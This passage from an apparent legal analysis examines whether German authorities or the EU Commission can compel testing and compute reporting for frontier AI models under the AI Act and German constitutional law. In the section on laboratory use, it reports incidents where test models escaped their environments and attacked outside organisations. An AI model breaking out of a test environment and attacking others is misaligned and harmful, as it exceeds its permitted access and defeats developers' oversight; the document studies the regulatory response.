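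The Bundestag never voted on testing AI models, and other governments can outvote Germany in the Council, where the member states' ministers decide on EU laws. But the directly elected European Parliament also has to agree, and the Basic Law accepts this way of legislating in the fields that Germany has transferred to the EU. The Federal Constitutional Court intervenes only in exceptional cases, for instance if an EU institution has obviously exceeded its powers.

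A German authority that relies on a regulation must still meet the usual requirements. The regulation must contain a power to take the measure, and either the regulation or German law must make that authority responsible. The KI-MIG names the German authorities responsible for AI systems, while the AI Act itself makes the Commission responsible for models.

### The rule that binds the Commission

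The Commission also needs a legal basis for its orders. In the leading case, its inspectors tried to examine the Frankfurt offices of the chemical company Hoechst in January 1987 because they suspected a plastics cartel. Hoechst refused to let them in without a court search warrant. The Commission imposed a penalty of 1,000 ECU (the forerunner of the euro) for each day it refused, and Hoechst sued.

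In Hoechst (46/87 and 227/88), the European Court of Justice held in 1989 that public authorities may intervene in a person's or company's private activities only if they have a legal basis and reasons laid down by law (paragraph 19). The court found this protection in the legal systems of all the member states and recognised it as a general principle of European law. Hoechst still lost because a 1962 regulation allowed the inspection.

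The judges added that the Commission had to respect national procedures if it wanted to overcome a company's resistance by force. A national court could check whether the force was arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection was necessary. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus, gives national judges almost the same role when the AI Office inspects the premises of companies whose AI systems it supervises.

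Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights puts the rule in writing. Any limitation of a Charter right must be provided for by law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate. Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business, which testing and reporting duties would limit. Unlike Article 12 of the Basic Law, it does not mention nationality. An American developer that challenges the Commission in the EU courts in Luxembourg can therefore invoke its business freedom, which it could not do before the Federal Constitutional Court.

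The Digital Omnibus applies the test to its ban on certain AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital (one of the numbered reasons before the articles of an EU law) why the ban is a justified interference with business freedom. The ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and it requires only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards from providers whose systems have another purpose.

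EU law has a counterpart to the essentialness doctrine. Under Article 290 TFEU, the Parliament and the Council may authorise the Commission to supplement or amend only the non-essential elements of a law. They must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the authorisation. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders because they contained essential elements (C-355/10). The rules let border guards stop and search boats and take them to a non-EU country. The judges considered these to be political choices that affected people's rights so seriously that the legislature had to make them itself.

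The AI Act's compute threshold is a good test of this limit. The Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations by a delegated act, roughly the EU equivalent of a German ordinance, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months. The Act states the purpose of such changes but sets no numerical range for them.

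Moderate adjustments should therefore be lawful, but a reduction to 10^23 might not be. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its guidelines use 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. If the Commission lowered the systemic-risk threshold to that level, practically every general-purpose model would fall into the strictest category, and the legislature's distinction between the two groups would disappear. A court could well treat that as a change to an essential element.

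### When a developer must notify the Commission

Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has an equivalent impact. For the presumption at 10^25 operations, the "cumulative" training compute counts. Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

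6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

The model exceeds the threshold by 80 percent. It reaches 10^25 floating-point operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens, a little over halfway through training. On the ten thousand chips from the earlier example, the run takes about 52 days and passes the threshold on day 29.

Under the sample reporting order, the developer would have to report by day 43. *Article 52* in the European Commission's edition sets an earlier deadline, two weeks from when the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". A developer that fixes the model's size and the amount of training text in advance knows by the first day that the condition will be met, so it has to notify the Commission by day 14, about four weeks before the German report would be due.

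Because the threshold applies to "cumulative" computation, the developer in the earlier example has to add the two training stages together, even though neither reaches the threshold alone. Without this wording, a German drafter would have to decide whether to combine the stages. Under Recital 111 of the Act, the total includes all computation meant to improve the model before its release, including the production of artificial training data.

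The developer can try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its training was so inefficient that the model performs no better than much smaller ones. The developer has to provide the evidence, and the model stays in the category if the Commission is not convinced. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative. A developer whose model the Commission has designated may ask for reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

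The notification duty in Article 52 is the closest rule in force to the reporting order. It covers models rather than training runs, so a developer that abandons a run early may have nothing to notify. Developers also notify the Commission, not a German regulator. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but not to pass the training dates and compute figures on to the BNetzA or the BSI.

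### The developer's tests and the Commission's powers

The developer of a model in the systemic-risk category must evaluate it with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). This includes adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. It chooses the testers and runs the evaluation itself, whereas under the German testing order an authority would do so.

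According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice that describes how to meet these duties. The code cannot fill gaps in the Act. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council describe the legal effect of such codes as limited and say that following one does not create a presumption of compliance. A developer may show in other ways that it meets its duties.

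If the Commission doubts a developer's work, it can use four powers. *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* in the European Commission's edition contain the first three:

- Under Article 91, the Commission may demand the developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, up to the source code, and can appoint independent experts.
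- Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
- Under Article 101, it may impose fines.

The Act calls the measures "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists refusing access for an evaluation and failing to carry out a measure under Article 93 among the grounds for a fine. Under German law, a request with such consequences is clearly an interference.

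Article 92 allows an evaluation in two situations. The AI Office may check whether a developer complies with the Act if the information it has collected is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The words "in particular" mean a warning is not required. The AI Office also does not have to show that harm is already probable, so it can act on the kind of poorly understood risk for which German police need a special statute. It must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which every member state, including Germany, has a representative.

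Under Article 93, the Commission may demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern". Restricting or recalling a model is usually harsher, but the text requires only that it be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably use the Charter's proportionality test to demand strong evidence for restrictions and recalls too. Otherwise the Commission could avoid the stricter condition by choosing the more drastic measure.

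A developer can challenge a binding Commission decision in the EU's General Court, but under Article 278 TFEU the decision stays in force unless the court grants a separate request to suspend it. Under German law, a challenge normally suspends the decision automatically. The EU rule gives the Commission an advantage in any dispute about a few weeks' delay.

The duties for developers have applied since 2 August 2025. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that Article 101 did not apply from that date, and the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

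The European Commission prefers to start by holding technical discussions with developers rather than imposing fines. Before its powers took effect, it called these discussions its "first tool of choice" and said it would continue and possibly intensify them. They resemble the voluntary cooperation that the DE-AISI seeks in Germany, but a developer that refuses to talk to the Commission knows that a formal request may follow.

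### The 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, changed who supervises AI systems. This makes it less likely that the BNetzA can regulate a frontier developer through the developer's chatbot. The Omnibus did not change Articles 51 to 55, the Commission's powers over models in Articles 88 to 94, or the fines in Article 101.

Under the new Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the same company, or companies in the same group, made both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The exceptions include systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, and certain systems for critical infrastructure. An ordinary chatbot from a frontier developer falls under none of the exceptions. If the BNetzA has good reason to suspect that the chatbot violates the Act, it may send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has up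 to four months to say whether it will act.

The amendment also makes the AI Office responsible for testing the high-risk systems under its supervision that need an outside assessment before they go on sale. The Office must entrust the testing to approved bodies, and the developer pays. The European Parliament and Council limited this provision to *systems*, although they could have written a similar one for models in the same text. That makes it difficult to argue that the rest of the Act implies an approval requirement for models.

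The AI Office's inspection powers also differ between systems and models. It may now enter business premises, copy records and question staff for the systems it supervises, but Articles 91 and 92 give it no comparable right for models. Under a recital, the AI Office should not use a related general power to get around the conditions on its specific powers over systems. The Federal Constitutional Court similarly refused to let the youth prison derive a power from its task.

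### What is missing from the Act

The following table compares the Act with the two sample orders:

| Point | Sample orders | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the compute figures | A German authority | The Commission |
| What triggers the report | Each training run above 10^25 operations | Each general-purpose model that meets or will meet the condition |
| Who tests as a matter of routine | A German authority | The developer |
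| When officials test | Before every release | When the AI Office has grounds under Article 92 |
| Waiting period before release | 30 days | None |

A developer that has notified the Commission and completed its own tests may release its model immediately, without waiting for a certificate or a reply. If the AI Office requests access before then, and if Article 92 applies to unreleased models at all, the developer must grant access within the period set in the request, but the request does not stop the release.

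The Commission might be able to delay a particular model by using its Article 93 power to restrict availability, if there were serious evidence against that model. It could not use this power to make all new models wait 30 days, because that would introduce a general approval procedure that the legislature left out. Under Article 290 TFEU, the Commission could not add anything so important even by a delegated act.

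German authorities cannot use these powers themselves. Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the chapter on general-purpose models (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) likewise describes the AI Office as the sole authority for these rules. If the BNetzA based a testing order on Article 92, a German court would find that the article provides a suitable power but annul the order because the wrong authority had used it.

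The BNetzA can, however, ask the Commission to act when its own supervision of AI systems requires it. Suppose it is investigating the Hamburg recruitment tool and cannot finish because the American developer refuses to explain how the underlying model ranks people. Under Article 75(3), it can ask the AI Office to obtain the missing information. The BSI could send the Commission its findings about a model's hacking abilities, and an evaluator from the DE-AISI might serve as one of the Commission's independent experts. In each case the Commission would decide whether to use its powers.

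### Does the Act apply inside the laboratory?

Even the Commission's powers may begin only when a developer puts a model on the market. This became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI test model attacked Hugging Face, and a Claude model reached the internet during a test at Anthropic and broke into three outside organisations.

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the AI Office's inquiries as the first test of the Act's limits. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, said in October that such requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the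 world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot escape.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

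The companies have a strong textual argument. Article 2(8), reprinted in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, therefore concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this probably does not help the Commission much, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in hardly fits that definition.

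The Commission can cite Article 55 to argue that developers have duties before they release a model. The article obliges them to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release or use, and the word "development" would add little if everything before release were exempt. Article 52 also requires developers to notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will pass the threshold, and they usually know this before training has finished. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life cycle starts with its main training run, although guidelines do not bind the courts.

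Under recital 97, the duties for models should not apply if a developer uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that uses an unreleased model to summarize staff meetings should therefore not be subject to these duties. If it uses the model to repair security flaws in its public chatbot, the Commission could argue that the work is essential to the service. The recital probably cannot override the research exemption, but many internal uses are ordinary work rather than research.

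One way to reconcile these provisions is to make the exemption depend on what happens to the model later. If the developer releases it in the EU, its risk assessment has to cover development too, and ignoring an escape during testing would be a violation. If the developer keeps the model for research and eventually deletes it, the exemption applies. This reading gives both "development" and the exemption some meaning, but the Commission might not know whether the Act applied to an incident until months afterwards.

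The purpose of the rules favours a broader reading, because a model that can break out of its test environment can do damage before anybody sells it. The principle of legality favours a narrower one, especially for fines. In a 1984 case about a German meat processor (117/83), the Court of Justice held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. The Commission could probably defend its requests for information more easily than a fine of several hundred million euros, because it may need the information to find out what kind of testing took place and whether the companies later released the models. The requests it has sent do not settle how far the Act reaches.

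The dispute affects the German testing order indirectly. If the Commission wins, it will have more power over unreleased models, but German authorities will have none. If the companies win, part of the development stage will fall outside the Act, and the Bundestag may have more room to regulate it.

### Could the Bundestag add German rules?

In fields such as the single market, member states can legislate only to the extent that the EU has not. A German statute requiring official tests or compute reports could therefore cover only what the AI Act leaves open.

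The argument that member states have no room to add their own requirements begins with recital 1 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The recital describes the Act as preventing member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. Lawyers call this full harmonisation, which means that national rules may not be stricter than the EU's. The Act does permit stricter national rules on a few subjects, such as protecting workers when employers use AI. These permissions would be largely unnecessary if member states could always add requirements.

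A German waiting period would also create the kind of obstacle the Act is meant to remove. French customers could use a new model a month before German ones. If each of the 27 member states introduced its own test, a developer would face 27 official evaluations of the same model.

However, recital 1 mentions AI *systems*, which the Act elsewhere carefully distinguishes from models. A recital also has no binding force of its own. Under a protocol to the EU treaties, when the EU acts in a field, it occupies only the elements its law governs. The Act contains no procedure for official tests before a model's release, so a defender of a German statute could argue that this element remains open to national law.

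The first reading seems stronger for a testing statute that covers models about to enter the EU market. The Act's chapter on such models provides for notification, tests by the developer and supervision from Brussels, and the legislature seems to have deliberately left out an approval procedure. A reporting statute would burden developers less, but it would use the same threshold and nearly the same deadline as Article 52. The government could get most of the information with less legal risk by persuading the Commission to share it.

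It is less clear whether the Act prevents Germany from regulating training runs for models that a developer does not intend to release. A company that relies on the Act's research exemption would have some difficulty arguing that its laboratory tests fall outside the Act and that the Act still prevents Germany from regulating them. It could answer that the EU deliberately left research free, and recital 1 does mention "development". But a German statute on these runs would at least not duplicate or obstruct a European procedure. A German duty to report large research runs is therefore more likely to be allowed than a 30-day wait before a public release.

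The exception for national rules in Article 114(5) TFEU would not be much use to Germany. It lets a member state introduce stricter rules after harmonisation if new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment reveals a problem specific to that state. AI-assisted hacking affects every member state, and it is not an environmental or workplace problem in the usual sense.

The E-Commerce Directive also protects developers that run their European business from Dublin, because an online service generally has to follow the rules of the member state where its provider is established. Other member states may, under certain conditions, restrict a particular service for reasons such as public security. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that Austria could not use this exception for a general law on online platforms, in a case brought by Google's Irish subsidiary and others (C-376/22).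 A German testing statute would probably face the same problem if it covered chatbots offered from Ireland. If it exempted them, it would mostly burden developers in Germany, few of which are at the frontier.

The Bundestag could try to avoid these obstacles by treating frontier models as a matter of national security. Article 2(3) of the AI Act does not affect the member states' competences in this field. On a broad reading, Germany could therefore require tests of any model that might help a hostile state attack German power stations. Governments would favour this reading because they often have to act on intelligence they cannot share with the other 26 member states.

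The Court of Justice has read a similar exclusion more narrowly. In La Quadrature du Net (C-511/18), decided in 2020, it held that a member state cannot escape EU law simply by stating that a measure serves national security. The case concerned duties on telecommunications companies to store customers' data. EU law still applied because the state was imposing duties on private companies, not acting directly through its own agencies. The testing order similarly imposes duties on AI developers. Germany could still argue that the AI Act's exclusion covers the order, because the Act is worded differently and the Court has not yet interpreted that wording. The argument would be fairly strong for a secret evaluation of a model that intelligence services expected a hostile state to use, but weak for a routine test of every new chatbot.

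The exclusion in Article 2(3) preserves whatever powers Germany has, but it does not give the BNetzA or the BSI new ones. A regulator without a statutory power would still need the Bundestag to enact one.

German authorities may still be able to use their existing powers in an emergency. In the earlier example of the hospital control systems, the Munich developer could argue that only the Commission may restrict models. The Bavarian authority could answer that Article 88 makes the Commission's powers exclusive only for enforcing the AI Act, and that its own order averts a concrete danger to patients under police law. That answer seems convincing for a delay of 12 days, particularly if the authority informs the AI Office at once. It would be much less convincing if Bavaria used it for every model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

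## Whether the duty to protect can replace a statute

The AI Act leaves frontier models to the Commission, and the older German statutes support only narrow or exceptional orders. A German regulator could still look for the missing power in the constitution. The Basic Law restrains the state, but it also obliges the state to shield people's basic rights from harm by others. German lawyers call this the duty to protect (Schutzpflicht). An argument for the testing order could go like this:

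1. The state must protect life and health.
2. An untested frontier model may threaten both.
3. The basic rights bind the executive directly.
4. An authority may therefore order a test, or even has to, although no statute empowers it.

It is hard to derive a power to give orders from the state's duty to protect. This is so even though hardly anybody disputes that the duty exists or that the basic rights bind officials, and even though some models may well threaten lives.

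### Where the duty comes from

In 1974 the Bundestag voted to end punishment for abortions that a doctor performed in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the reform down on 25 February 1975 (BVerfGE 39, 1). Article 2(2) of the Basic Law guarantees the right to life, and Article 1(1) obliges the state to protect human dignity. The judges concluded from these articles that the state must also protect life, including unborn life, against other people. If parliament could not achieve this in any other way, it had to use criminal law. Two judges dissented, arguing that basic rights exist to restrain the state and that the majority had turned them into a reason for punishing people.

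In its second abortion judgment, in 1993, the Federal Constitutional Court reaffirmed the duty to protect and held that the legislature had to prohibit abortion in principle. Both judgments restricted some people's freedom in order to protect somebody else's life, as a testing order would. But the judges were reviewing statutes and told parliament what kind of law it had to pass, and nobody suggested that an administrative authority could have banned abortion without a statute.

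The German Federal Constitutional Court was unusually detailed in what it prescribed in the abortion cases. It normally leaves parliament wide discretion, as in its 2021 climate decision. According to the headnotes of that decision, the state must protect life and health against the risks of climate change, and it may owe this duty to future generations too. The duty to protect against environmental harm applies regardless of who or what causes it. By the same logic, it should not matter whether a dangerous model was developed in Germany or abroad. However, the court finds a violation only if the state has taken no precautions, if its measures are obviously unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall far short of the goal.

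Germany's climate act required a 55 percent cut in emissions by 2030 compared with 1990 (Bodle and Sina, 2021, *The German Federal Constitutional Court's Decision on the Climate Change Act*). The complainants wanted a much larger cut, but the judges found no violation of the duty to protect, according to the Ecologic Institute (2021). The complainants won only on the missing rules for the years after 2030, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021).

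Even that partial victory rested on a different argument, that Germany had a limited carbon budget left and that using most of it before 2030 would later force the country to restrict people's freedom drastically. Someone suing over AI would struggle to make the same argument, because nobody can calculate how releasing a model today would restrict people's freedom in 2035, whereas scientists can estimate how much of the carbon budget a tonne of emissions uses up.

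### Why a duty is not yet a power

The duty to protect applies to the executive. In September 1977 the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the president of the German employers' association, and demanded the release of imprisoned members. Schleyer's son asked the Constitutional Court to make the government comply. The court rejected the application days before the kidnappers murdered Schleyer. It confirmed that the state had to protect his life, but left the choice of means to the government.

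A regulator might find another episode from the same crisis more encouraging. While Schleyer was missing, the authorities cut RAF prisoners off from each other and their lawyers, although no statute clearly permitted this. They relied on necessity, a criminal law defence for people who break a rule to avert a greater harm, and the Federal Court of Justice accepted this for the time being. The Bundestag then passed an act on such contact bans, which took effect on 2 October, less than four weeks after the kidnapping.

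This is probably the best German precedent for acting first and obtaining a statute afterwards. But a particular man's life was in immediate danger, and the government evidently did not want to rely on necessity for long. Many scholars reject the necessity defence as a source of state power altogether, because officials could use it to get around almost any limit set by parliament. Necessity would be a very weak basis for a routine 30-day test of models that nobody has found to be dangerous.

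The fourth step of the regulator's argument would also justify far too much, because almost every regulation protects somebody's life, health or property. If the duty to protect were enough, the police could search homes for weapons and a ministry could set speed limits without a statute. The reservation of statute would then apply only to the few burdens that protect nobody. The developer's occupational freedom also binds the authority as directly as the public's right to life does, and parliament must decide, at least in outline, how to weigh the two.

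The duty matters more when an authority already has a power. In the example of the model that could break into hospital control systems, the Bavarian authority "may" prohibit the release under its police powers. If patients could die and nothing else would protect them, a court might find that prohibiting the release was the only lawful decision. The authority would then have to act, and a patient could sue to make it do so, but its power would still come from the police act.

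### The insulin plant in Frankfurt

One German court used the duty to protect to stop Hoechst from producing human insulin with genetically engineered bacteria, although no statute banned it. The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany* describes a $40 million project in three stages: growing the bacteria, extracting proinsulin (a precursor of insulin), and making the insulin itself. The state administration approved the second stage but reversed its decision after objections.

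Germany had no act on genetic engineering at the time. Safety guidelines had existed since 1978, but they bound only public institutions. The authorities therefore licensed the plant under the Federal Immission Control Act, a general statute on industrial plants and pollution. In a Bundestag parliamentary question, the Greens called a 1988 ordinance the only substantive rule on gene technology in force. They also complained that the licensing authorities lacked expertise and referred every biological safety question to a committee of experts, whose role in the licensing procedure nobody had defined.

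Neighbours of the plant challenged the permits and asked for interim relief. On 6 November 1989 the Hessian Higher Administrative Court in Kassel (VGH Kassel, 8 TH 685/89) ruled in their favour. It held that companies could build and operate such plants only under an express statutory rule on the use of gene technology, and that neither the Immission Control Act nor any other statute was sufficient. According to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*, Hoechst had to stop construction immediately.

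The judges started from the state's duty to protect the neighbours' life and health. They considered gene technology so new and potentially so dangerous that parliament had to decide whether to allow it at all, as it had done for nuclear energy before the Kalkar case. Until parliament decided, the neighbours did not have to tolerate the plant.

The judges did not need to find that this plant would hurt anybody, and it might well have passed a closer examination. Hoechst worked with E. coli, a common gut bacterium. *Biologische Sicherheit bei der Nutzung der Gentechnik* (Gloede, Bechmann and colleagues, 1993), a study for the Bundestag's technology assessment office, found that hardly anyone on either side of the scientific debate considered work with the best-studied E. coli safety strains in closed facilities unmanageable.

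### How the decision reversed the rule

Since the nineteenth century, the reservation of statute has normally protected private people by stopping officials from acting without a statute. In Kassel, the lack of a statute stopped a private company instead. On this reasoning, parliament could block a technology by not passing a law on it.

Lawyers heavily criticised the decision. Vitzthum and Geddert-Steinacher, whose expert opinion Gloede and colleagues used, objected that a ban on exercising a basic right needs justification, while exercising the right does not. The federal government took a similar view in a reply to the Greens, *Beherrschbarkeit der Umwelt- und Gesundheitsgefahren gentechnischer Produktionsanlagen, Laboratorien und gentechnisch hergestellter Produkte* (Bundesregierung, 1990). It called the court's constitutional reasoning unconvincing, whether or not the court had assessed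 the danger correctly. It saw no need to halt other approvals and no legal way to do so, but it considered a binding statute indispensable in the long run.

The decision is also hard to reconcile with its premise that only parliament could settle the matter, which should have made the judges careful not to settle it themselves. Parliament could have chosen a duty to notify, a licence or strict liability. By stopping the plant until parliament acted, the judges imposed the most drastic option. They also left it unclear which other technologies need parliament's permission in advance. Gloede and colleagues thought the court had paid too little attention to how much risks differ between technologies.

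But Gerd Winter and his co-authors, who wrote a second expert opinion for the same study, defended the court and welcomed how radical its ruling was. In their view, society no longer accepts technical progress automatically and should release a new technology only by a common decision.

The best version of this defence concerns people who bear a risk they never agreed to. If a company introduces a technology whose accidents could reach the whole neighbourhood, and parliament does nothing, the neighbours lose some of their safety without any vote on it. Calling this outcome "freedom" leaves out the neighbours. Hoechst also needed a permit, which officials had granted, so the state had helped to create the risk. A court reviewing that permit could properly ask whether parliament had given the officials suitable criteria.

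The point about the permit is convincing, but it does not require a general rule that a new technology is forbidden until parliament allows it. The judges could have suspended Hoechst's permit on narrower grounds, either because the officials had not examined the biological risks properly or because the criteria in the Immission Control Act did not cover them.

### The Genetic Engineering Act of 1990

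The government had already adopted a bill on gene technology in July 1989. The Bundestag first debated it nine days after the Kassel decision and heard experts for three days in January 1990. On 29 March it rejected the Greens' call for a five-year moratorium and passed the Genetic Engineering Act with the votes of the governing coalition. The act took effect on 1 July.

Gloede and colleagues write that such a long and disputed law had rarely gone through parliament so fast. They attribute the speed partly to the Kassel decision and partly to the wish to secure German research and industry. Two European directives of April 1990 added to the pressure, although Gill (1995), in *Splicing genes, splitting society*, thinks parliament would have passed the act without them.

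The act contained the express decision that the Kassel judges had demanded. It permitted genetic engineering but required companies and researchers to notify the authorities or obtain their consent. Gill describes the political conflict as still bitter five years later. Hoechst did not start regular insulin production in Frankfurt until 1998.

Other courts and most scholars did not adopt the Kassel reasoning. When the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) reviewed a later version of the Genetic Engineering Act, it held that the legislature has a particular duty of care while science cannot settle the technology's long-term consequences. It upheld precautionary rules for genetically modified crops without requiring proof that the crops were dangerous. The Bundestag could therefore pass precautionary AI rules before a disaster occurs, as far as EU law leaves it room, but the judgment does not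 give the BNetzA or the BSI the same freedom.

### Could the reasoning return for frontier models?

Frontier AI is similar in that it is new, experts disagree about its risks, an accident could harm people who never used the model, and the Bundestag has not decided whether developers may release frontier models untested.

The Kassel decision would still do little to help a regulator who wanted to issue the testing order. The judges objected to officials deciding about a new technology without clear instructions from parliament. If they were right, a regulator could not decide on its own that 30 days of testing make a frontier model acceptable. The decision supports a ban until parliament acts, not letting officials set conditions in the meantime. It helps even less with the reporting order, because reporting the dates and size of a training run does not by itself protect anyone's life.

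Hoechst's neighbours could challenge a permit, but a developer releases a model without any official decision. A citizen who wanted to use the ruling to stop a release would therefore have to sue the authority for an order against the developer, and the judges would ask which provision allows the authority to issue one.

There is also now legislation on frontier models, the EU's AI Act. Since an EU regulation can take the place of a German statute, even a judge who agreed with the Kassel court could conclude that the Act contained the legislative decision that court required. A German court that prohibited what the Act permits would also risk violating EU law. Before the Act, applying the Kassel rule consistently would have been absurd, because it could have made ChatGPT illegal in Germany from its release in November 2022, along with every similar model, regardless of risk.

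The argument is slightly stronger for models that a company uses only for research, because the AI Act may not cover them. If such a model escaped from its test environment and attacked a hospital, the victims could fairly complain that no legislature had dealt with the risk. But the developer could invoke the freedom of research in Article 5(3) of the Basic Law. The state may restrict this freedom only to protect other constitutional interests, such as life, and it needs a statute even for that.

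### What a claimant could obtain if parliament did nothing

A person who thinks the Bundestag is neglecting AI risks can file a constitutional complaint against its failure to act. Suppose a dialysis patient argues that AI-assisted attacks on hospitals threaten her life and that Germany should test models before release. She would have to show that the danger affects her personally, though it may also affect millions of others, and that the existing protection is obviously inadequate. The government would point to the AI Act, the police laws, the BSI and the DE-AISI. These may not protect her very well, but it would be hard to argue that they give her no protection. Her chances would improve after several deadly attacks, particularly if the Commission had failed to use its powers.

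Even if she won, the judges would almost certainly not order a 30-day test, because parliament could choose other means of protecting her. They would declare that the Bundestag had violated its duty and tell it to act, perhaps by a deadline. In the climate case, as Bodle and Sina report, parliament had until the end of 2022 to amend the act. Compensation is unlikely, because German courts generally hold that parliament owes its legislative duties to the public as a whole.

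The Constitutional Court can go further and set temporary rules itself. It did so in both abortion judgments, and the rules applied until parliament passed a new law. But in those cases the judges were filling a gap they had created by striking down a statute, in a field parliament had regulated for a century. The court would probably hesitate to invent a testing procedure for AI models, with its own evaluators, deadlines and rules on secrecy.

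Even a successful constitutional complaint can achieve little. During the pandemic, people with disabilities filed one because they feared that doctors would pass them over if intensive care beds ran out. In December 2021 the Constitutional Court held that parliament had violated its duty to protect them from discrimination, and told it to act without delay. In November 2022 the Bundestag passed rules on allocating beds, but doctors challenged them as a restriction on their occupational freedom. In September 2025 the Court declared the rules void because the Basic Law did not give the federal parliament the power to make them.

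Almost four years after winning their case, the complainants lost the federal rules that had resulted from it. The duty to protect did not give even the Bundestag a power it lacked under the constitution, so it is hard to see how the duty could give the BNetzA one.

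## Why the comparison with licensed industries breaks down

The constitution does not give regulators the power to impose safety conditions on frontier AI developers either. Supporters of compulsory testing make the simpler argument that Germany already controls other risky industries in advance. Companies need official approval before they start a reactor, sell a new medicine or accept bank deposits, and laboratories need it before they work with dangerous engineered viruses.

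These regulators make the company show that its reactor or tablet is safe, and don't have to prove that it would hurt somebody. The company may lose months or years of sales while officials review its evidence. A 30-day test of a model that might help someone make a pathogen seems modest by comparison, and it is hard to see why the company behind that model should be treated more leniently than one that sells cough syrup.

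The comparison with licensed industries is a good argument for a new law. It doesn't help a regulator who has to act without one, because parliament first required a permit in all four industries, and no statute requires a permit to release an AI model.

### The TÜV proposal

The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, currently makes this case most concretely. In September 2026 it demanded mandatory tests for especially powerful models before developers may put them on the market. Authorities or independent organisations with a public mandate could carry out the tests. Its president, Dirk Stenkamp, pointed to the security incidents of the preceding months.

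TÜV-Verband followed with a fuller plan, the white paper *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, written with TÜV AI.Lab, the inspection companies' joint AI venture. Evaluators would examine a model during development, before release and again in operation, according to *Frontier-KI*, a 3 November article in *manage it*, a magazine for IT managers. Inspectors who know power plants or vehicles would join them when a company uses the model in those settings. The white paper also calls for an internationally binding safety framework.

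The plan does ask for new law, at least in substance, because a test is mandatory only if a legislature makes it so. manage it expressly calls the proposal a political demand and not a general testing duty already in force. The association's lobbying points the same way. In the Bundestag's lobbying register, TÜV-Verband's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) lists clear rules on testing general-purpose models among the things it wanted from the Digital Omnibus. The EU then adopted the Omnibus without changing the AI Act's duties for such models. (The association's members would presumably earn money from compulsory tests, which is worth knowing but does not make the proposal wrong.)

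The history of the inspection companies illustrates how testing becomes compulsory. After a boiler exploded in a Mannheim brewery in 1865, boiler owners in the region founded a voluntary association to inspect their boilers. In 1872 a Prussian act required operators to have their boilers inspected regularly. Similarly, a TÜV engineer today can fail a car with worn brakes, but the owner brings the car in only because road traffic law requires it.

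### Forbidden until permitted

German lawyers call the usual licensing arrangement a prohibition subject to permission (Verbot mit Erlaubnisvorbehalt). The legislature forbids an activity and lets an authority lift the prohibition for applicants who meet set conditions. In most industries the legislature does not object to the activity itself and only wants an official to check it beforehand, so an applicant who meets the conditions has a right to the permit.

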